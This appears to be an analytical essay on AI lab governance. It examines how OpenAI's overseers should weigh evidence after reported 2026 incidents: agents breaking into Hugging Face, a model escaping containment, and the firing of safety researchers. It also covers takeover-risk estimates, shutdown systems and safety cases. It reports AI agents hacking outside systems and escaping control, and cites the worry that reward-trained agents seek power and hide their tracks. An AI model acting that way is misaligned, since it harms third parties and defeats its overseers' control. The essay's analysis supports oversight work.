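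In late July OpenAI said its review had so far found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. That statement could have been honest, since the company was still searching. The committee can check by comparing when someone at OpenAI first recognised each incident with when the company told the victim. Long gaps would be hard to excuse. The date the committee itself found out matters most for deciding whether management misled its overseers, but outsiders don't have it.

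At the end of September, OpenAI scrapped a planned model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is among the best evidence in management's favour if management made it alone, but the committee may have used its strongest power to insist on it.

### The three dismissals as a problem of evidence

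On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information by going outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies. *OpenAI Fires 3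 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to the committee and two advisory groups. Across that letter, which appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and their public comments, they give a specific reply to each point.

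| Researcher | Apparent subject of the complaint | Reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | His messages, compared with the rules in force on each date |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and reported an accidental click within minutes | The IT request and the email logs |
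| Balesni | Contacts with outsiders about joint safety commitments | He worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details | Messages to his managers, and the board members' own recollections |
| All three | A leak to *The Information* about Astra | They weren't the source and don't know who was | Access logs, though these may prove nothing |

OpenAI's general statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a company would say that three people had violated its policies whether it had caught them breaking important rules or was looking for an excuse to dismiss critics. Much the same is true of the researchers' denials. Their specific claims deserve a little more weight, because Wang would be foolish to invent an IT request that OpenAI could look up.

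The dismissals look suspicious partly because two of the three people dismissed had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. If only 10% of the employees who might have broken these rules had worked on it, the chance that at least two of the three would have done so is about 3%. But people who deal with outsiders handle more confidential material and have more opportunities to break the rules. If half of the likely offenders had worked on the investigation, the chance would be 50%, and the overlap would be little reason for suspicion.

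There are at least three plausible explanations. The researchers may have knowingly broken important rules. They may have broken rules that were unclear or brand new, in which case sudden dismissal was harsh but not sinister. Or management may have used minor breaches as a pretext for removing people who were too open with outsiders. The best test for a pretext is to compare how OpenAI treated similar breaches elsewhere in the company. For example, if a recruiter who opened the wrong email got a warning, the committee should ask why Wang lost her job.

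The committee had good reason to look into the dismissals even if it thought the stated reasons were probably not a pretext. It relies on safety staff and outside evaluators for information that management might not volunteer, and the researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would harm oversight even if all three dismissals were justified. Within a week or two, an outside lawyer could read OpenAI's investigation file, check the records in the table and interview the researchers. Any committee member who had worked with Balesni would be a witness and would have to step aside.

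Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable enough to monitor, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups, and to honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They did not ask the committee for their jobs back or for an inquiry. The committee could support all three requests without deciding who was right about the dismissals. Clear rules would also help management, since a future breach would be much easier to prove. The researchers also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody had ever put this to them. An accusation that serious shouldn't circulate among staff without the accused getting a chance to answer it.

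### Safety cases and outside assessors

In November OpenAI announced several of the changes its critics had wanted. On 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would work inside the company. METR's inclusion addresses the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. They had also feared that outsiders would get much less access, and that fear was better founded. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

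OpenAI also worked on its ability to stop a model. Its news page *Safety* lists the 9 November launch of Control Room, which tracks and stops AI workloads. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Management must also review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company admitted isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

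The safety cases could matter most. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an aspiration and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under this rule, a lab needs evidence to continue, so it should stop when in doubt. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they were in doubt. The protection the rule gives depends on who judges the documents. If managers approve their own safety cases, they may overlook the same things twice. If the committee has to approve the most important ones, it can limit managers' authority without having to accuse anyone.

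### Which responses the overseers used

The overseers added a member and received briefings. They also oversaw a review of the July incident, but OpenAI ran it with advisers it had engaged, so it was not an independent inquiry into management. The embedded assessors resemble the monitors a board might install, except that management announced them and OpenAI set the protocols. They will be much more useful to the committee if they can report findings to it directly.

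There is no public sign that the committee ordered either pause, limited an executive's authority, reassigned anyone, or suspended or removed a leader. Kolter, its chair, told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee's concerns covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", in an interview that Fortune (2025) published. Neither he nor the committee appears to have spoken publicly about the Hugging Face incident, the pauses or the dismissals.

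### Did management correct itself?

The favourable reading is that no override was needed. Management stopped the tests, quarantined the model, published an embarrassing report and twice halted training at considerable cost. If the committee was about to order a pause, the executives' announcement made the order unnecessary. The committee may also have pushed for these steps in private, and executives who expect it to object will often act first. On this view, a formal order would only have caused a public dispute during an emergency.

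The less favourable reading is that the committee did not use its powers while problems accumulated. Warnings did not reach the right people in June, a second model escaped in September, victims learned of hacks late, and management dismissed METR's main technical contact. Executives decided when to pause, when to restart and what the outside investigators could examine. Even if management corrected itself after each failure, it may still have made too many mistakes.

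The committee's silence barely helps us choose between these readings. Suppose an active committee would stay publicly silent through such a year 80% of the time, and a passive one 95%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then think it only 54% likely that the committee was passive. The public learned about Kolter's two earlier requests to delay a model only because he testified under oath in a lawsuit, so there could easily be others.

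The public evidence falls far short of justifying an executive's removal, because it doesn't tie any particular leader to a lie or a reckless decision. A halt to training would have duplicated management's own pauses, although the committee had a strong case for requiring its approval before training restarted on 1 October. An independent inquiry into the missed warnings and late disclosures was clearly justified. OpenAI had admitted that early signals should have led to a faster response, and under its agreement, METR could not ask why they hadn't. If the committee never commissioned such an inquiry, that was probably its most serious omission.

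Each year, the committee could publish how many times it formally asked for a delay or a safeguard, how often management agreed, and how long it took to learn of each serious incident. This could let outsiders judge its work without revealing anything dangerous.

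## How the stakes of frontier AI change the threshold

By the thresholds in the earlier worked example, the public evidence about OpenAI in 2026 justified an inquiry but not an executive's removal. That example set the harm from leaving a dangerous executive in place at an arbitrary 100 units. Some people who work on AI safety think the real harm could include the deaths of most people alive. If they are right, there is an argument that overseers should act on much weaker evidence:

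1. A mistake by a frontier lab could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.
2. The harm could come before anyone has proof of the danger.
3. The lab's leaders control most of the evidence.
4. Overriding those leaders would reduce the risk.

The claim that an override would reduce the risk is the weakest of these, and the argument fails without it.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Paul Christiano's view matters more than most because he sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model. When he joined in September 2026, he estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thinks labs may soon automate AI research with AI researchers that build even better AI researchers. Labs also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks.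 If automated research produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before alignment became more robust, he expects people would permanently lose control of it and most people could die.

In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and that hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI systems had helped change his mind. Neither figure is precise. He wrote in September that his numbers didn't come from a model, and someone who put the risk at 6% could also call it more like 10% than 1%.

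Other estimates are hard to compare with his because they cover different outcomes and periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI will make normal life impossible within a year, by killing people or causing wars. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

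Experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doesn't believe machines are trying to take over or will do so soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that nobody has convincingly explained how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers.

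Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sceptical of imminent superintelligence but admits he knows of no decisive argument against it. He also points out that critics have often underestimated AI. In 2022, forecasters with excellent records gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Such underestimates make rapid progress more believable, but they are weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would try to seize control.

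Directors don't have to settle this dispute. Suppose they give Christiano's 10% estimate a one in five chance of being about right, and otherwise think the risk is 0.1%. Their overall estimate is still about 2%, which is very high for a disaster of this size.

Overseers should be careful where they use Christiano's 10% estimate of takeover risk. In the threshold formula, p is the probability that this executive did what the charge alleges. A board that used 10% as p would be suspecting its chief executive merely for working in a dangerous industry. The risk of a takeover affects only M, the harm if the charge is true and nobody acts. Suppose a dangerous executive at one lab would raise the chance of a takeover from 2% to 2.5%, and a takeover would do 200,000 units of harm. M is then 0.5% of 200,000, or 1,000 units.

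### Whether proof would come in time

Christiano thinks that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. A committee that gets quarterly reports might see two in that time. He also told Patel that the labs' governance probably isn't mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

Even on this view, overseers would probably get some warning. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a November lecture in which Christiano said the field had already seen roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad. OpenAI's staff also had warnings weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. So the possibility of a sudden disaster is a good reason to act on warnings that fall short of proof, but not to act without any warning.

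Overseers can roughly estimate the risk of waiting for better evidence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a monthly hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A 10% risk over a year corresponds to an H of about 0.105. If the hazard were constant, a three-month inquiry would account for a quarter of that H, which gives a 2.6% chance of catastrophe during the inquiry.

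Most of that risk would exist whatever one board did, so the harm from waiting is only the part that the board could prevent. But even if that part is small, it is a good reason to hold the next release during the inquiry.

### When leaders control the evidence

Leaders' control of most of the evidence matters mostly because a clean report should then reassure the board less. It doesn't change how sure the board needs to be before overriding them. Suppose the board thought there was a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, and executives chose tests so easy that a safe model was only 1.2 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. A clean result would lower that chance only to about 8%.

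A refusal to share evidence can also count against the leadership. Suppose 30% of executives with something to hide would refuse to hand over a test log, and so would 5% of honest ones, perhaps to protect a customer's secrets. If overseers had put the chance that an executive had something to hide at 10%, a refusal would raise it to 40%. By the original thresholds, this would justify reassignment even if M were only 100.

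This problem should shrink as outsiders get better access. OpenAI's protocols for its new embedded assessors cover publication and dispute resolution. If those protocols work, directors will have less reason to discount a clean report.

### The worked example with ten times the harm

In the original example, a mistaken inquiry, reassignment and removal cost 1, 10 and 40 units respectively, and the three responses would prevent 20%, 40% and 60% of the harm. If M rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the expected gains over doing nothing are:

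- inquiry: 200p − 1(1 − p) = 201p − 1
- reassignment: 400p − 10(1 − p) = 410p − 10
- removal: 600p − 40(1 − p) = 640p − 40

An inquiry now beats doing nothing when p is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Reassignment beats an inquiry when p is above 9/209, or about 4%, and removal beats reassignment when p is above 30/230, or about 13%. By this calculation, a board could be right to dismiss a chief executive who was probably innocent.

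But if the harm from all three mistakes also rises tenfold, every term in the comparison is ten times larger and the thresholds return to their original values. The thresholds depend on the ratio between the two kinds of harm, so increasing both by the same factor doesn't change them.

Those two cases treat all the responses alike. However dangerous AI becomes, a mistaken inquiry at a frontier lab still mostly wastes lawyers' fees and people's time, whereas a mistaken removal could put a worse person in charge of the same technology. So it makes sense to also try a case where only the harm from a mistaken removal rises tenfold, to 400.

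| What changes from the original example | Inquiry above | Reassignment above | Removal above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 31% | 60% |
| Harm from inaction is ten times higher | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |
| That harm and the costs of all mistakes are ten times higher | 5% | 31% | 60% |
| That harm and the cost of a mistaken removal are ten times higher | 0.5% | 4% | 66% |

In the last row, high stakes make removal slightly harder to justify than it was originally, because reassignment already prevents 400 units of harm and does only 10 units of harm if the charge is false. High stakes reduce the evidence needed for a response only if a mistaken response wouldn't do harm on a similar scale.

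### How a mistaken removal could be catastrophic

The most direct danger is a less careful successor. Suppose the board removes a careful chief executive and the replacement has a 10% chance of being dangerous. That adds 10% of 1,000, or 100 units, to the original 40 units. The threshold for choosing removal over reassignment rises from 13% to 39%. If the chance of a dangerous replacement is 27%, the threshold is back at 60%. Directors can reduce this chance by deciding who would take over before they vote and by asking how that person would have handled the last few releases, though keeping the plan secret would limit how openly they can ask.

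Staff may also leave. OpenAI employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft in 2023, and a lab with weaker safeguards could hire a whole research team in the same way. That would move the risk to a company the board doesn't control. If the researchers went to a more careful lab instead, the risk might fall.

Losing the lead to a competitor does harm only if the competitor is less careful. If the lab's leadership really is reckless, falling behind could make everyone safer, so losing the lead does harm mostly when the override was a mistake. Executives can argue against almost any delay by pointing to a rival, so directors should ask how large the lab's lead is and which safeguards the rival lacks.

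Christiano told Patel that if labs slow down for safety before securing their models and methods, someone could steal them and race ahead. According to Constantin, he also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. If he is right, a board can make a later override more useful by paying for better security now, which it can do without evidence against anyone.

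A false alarm can make people ignore the next warning. Wennerberg observes that few people outside a small community take predictions of catastrophe seriously, and Marcus thinks such predictions have mainly made the AI companies richer. If a board dismissed a popular chief executive to prevent a disaster and then couldn't show that there had been any danger, employees and regulators would probably ignore its next warning, even if the board had much better evidence that time. A board that opens an inquiry and reports that it found nothing should lose much less credibility.

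Overseers might also use a safety argument to take control for themselves. According to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Altman has named two worst outcomes for AI: people lose control of it, or a few people, companies or countries use it to impose their will on everyone else. An override meant to prevent a loss of control could concentrate power if the people who voted for it end up running the lab. Directors who want power would make the same safety argument as sincere ones, so the argument is not evidence of their motives. A lab could bar any director who votes to remove the chief executive from taking that job or joining a competitor for, say, two years. This rule would make a takeover less tempting and an honest board easier for staff to trust.

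### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning overseers can also act too often simply because there are several of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups whose members all want what is best for the group and can each act alone. If members sometimes misjudge the value of an action, the one most optimistic about it decides whether it happens. The paper calls the resulting excess of bad decisions the unilateralist's curse.

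In their model, each person estimates the value of the action with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that removing a lab's chief executive would be a mistake with a true value of −1. A single overseer would wrongly think it worthwhile about 16% of the time. If any one of several overseers could carry it out alone, the chance of a mistake would grow quickly:

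| Overseers who can each act alone | Chance that at least one acts by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |

If five overseers needed a majority instead, at least three would have to make the mistake at once, and the chance would fall to about 3% if their errors were independent. In 2023, OpenAI's four directors had discussed the case together and shared a memo that came largely from one colleague, so their vote protected against error much less than in this example.

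The same problem affects the labs. If five labs could each build a model that would do more harm than good, the one with the most optimistic leaders would probably build it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore also a reason to have overseers who can stop those leaders. But Bostrom and colleagues show that when each member of a group has a veto, the most pessimistic one can block something good. A foundation's board, its safety committee and the company's directors would halt too many releases if each could veto any of them.

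They recommend that people in this position defer to a vote or to existing rules, or at least ask what it means that nobody else wants to act. In one version of their model, four people who can each act alone do best if each acts only when their estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the estimation error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. Overseers who allow for it can largely avoid it.

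The obvious objection is that some of history's best decisions were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that other pressures may have discouraged independent action too much in the past.

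Boards probably do face such pressures, because part-time directors who get their information from a successful chief executive are already reluctant to act. Letting any two independent directors open an inquiry, as suggested earlier, is therefore safe enough, since a mistaken inquiry does little harm, but removing anyone should require a majority.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Valuing a takeover at 200,000 units was a guess, and someone who counts everyone who might live in the future could choose a far larger number. If M were 10 million instead of 1,000 and a mistaken removal still counted as a loss of 40, removal would be better than doing nothing at any probability above 1 in 150,000. Almost any anonymous rumour would meet that standard, so critics can fairly object that this reasoning would justify anything.

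The calculation goes wrong by assuming that only inaction can lead to catastrophe. Let d be the share of M that a mistaken removal would cause, for example through a reckless successor. Removal then beats doing nothing when

p > (W + dM) ÷ (W + dM + eM)

As M grows, W becomes negligible and the threshold approaches d ÷ (d + e). With e at 0.6, the limit is 1.6% if d is 1% and 14% if d is 10%. This limit doesn't depend on M, so describing a worse catastrophe no longer lowers the threshold. Anyone who wants to remove an executive on very weak evidence has to show that a mistaken removal is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

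This doesn't help with inquiries, because d is close to zero for them. Under the formula, a board would therefore investigate every rumour about a dangerous enough technology. But a committee that opened 50 inquiries a year would do most of them badly and might miss the one that mattered. So a formal inquiry should still start from a specific fact, however high the stakes.

### Halting a model and removing a person

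Overseers usually need less evidence to justify a short halt than to justify removing the chief executive. Suppose holding a model back for a month does 5 units of harm if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, releasing it does 1,000 units of harm, and testers have an even chance of finding and fixing the problem during that month. The halt is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 5 ÷ (5 + 500), or about 1%. Under the same conditions, removing the chief executive required a probability of at least 13%, and usually much more after counting the risk of a bad successor.

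The advantage shrinks as the halt gets longer. If a year's delay could let a careless competitor take the lead, and the board puts the harm from a mistaken halt at 100 units, the threshold rises to about 17%. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop frontier development. That supports a general slowdown somewhat, but it doesn't show what would happen if the board's lab were the only one to stop.

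A halt also does little good if the lab just waits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models part of the danger as coming from each step up in capability, so that part depends on how far the frontier moves rather than how fast. A lab that pauses for a month and then trains the same model with the same safeguards only delays this danger by a month. Overseers should therefore say what they expect the lab to do during a halt, such as repairing its shutdown system, and let work resume once the lab has done it. Christiano proposes a halt of this kind, in which labs would stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough, which could take 6 to 12 months. He admits that few others agree.

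Whether to halt a training run or a release depends on where the danger is. OpenAI never planned to release the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on releases would not have prevented the attack. Stopping a run early can also prevent a lab from creating an ability it doesn't know how to contain. The immediate effect is mostly to leave computers and staff idle, and the lab can normally resume from a saved copy of the model.

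Halting one model doesn't solve the problem of an executive who misleads the board, because the same person will report on the next one. A halt does give overseers time to find out whether the problem is the model or the executive. If they have to halt a third model because of false assurances from the same executive, they have evidence that the executive is unreliable and should stop treating each model as a separate problem.

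### Who should have to prove what

So far, overseers have had to show that something is wrong, but a safety case requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough. The idea entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how it spread to industries such as car making, healthcare and high-rise building. OpenAI supports safety cases for frontier training, but admits that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation.

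The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a release would be worth 20 units if the model is safe and would do 1,000 units of harm if it is dangerous. The lab should release it only if the chance of danger is below 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 2%. If overseers have the burden, they must show that the risk is above 2% to stop the release, whereas if executives have it, they must show that the risk is below 2% to go ahead. When good tests put the risk at 0.1% or at 30%, it makes no difference who has the burden. But often nobody can show which side of 2% a new model is on, and then whether it is released depends on who has the burden.

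There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the executives. They have the model, the logs and most of the experts, and they chose to create the risk. Putting the burden on them also removes their incentive to avoid tests that might find a problem, because missing evidence would then delay the release.

The strongest objection to requiring proof of safety is that it could block every model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that developers of the most capable systems can probably no longer rely on showing that a model is unable to do serious harm. It also says that no known safety case shows that a model can't cause harm in any setting because it is aligned. Labs can still argue that monitoring and other controls would stop a model that misbehaved, but that argument holds only where those controls are in place. If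 overseers demanded proof of safety in every setting, no lab could provide it, and the public would lose the benefits of models that were in fact safe.

This is a good objection to demanding certainty, but not to putting the burden of proof on executives. A committee could accept a safety case based on controls when a model will have only limited use inside the lab, then ask for more evidence before a wide release. It could also require itself to answer within two weeks and to name the missing evidence whenever it refuses. Without that duty, cautious directors could block models indefinitely by staying unconvinced. If a careful lab can't show that the risk is below 2%, stopping may be correct, though less useful if its competitors carry on. That is one reason for common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes such rules, along with limits on how capable superintelligence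 becomes relative to people.

The reversed burden of proof suits decisions about models much better than accusations against people. Executives can show they ran a particular test, but even an honest executive can't prove they have never misled the board. If overseers could dismiss executives for failing to prove their innocence, they could dismiss anyone they liked. When an executive can't make the safety case for a model, overseers should block its release, but they should dismiss the executive only if they can prove a charge that justifies it.
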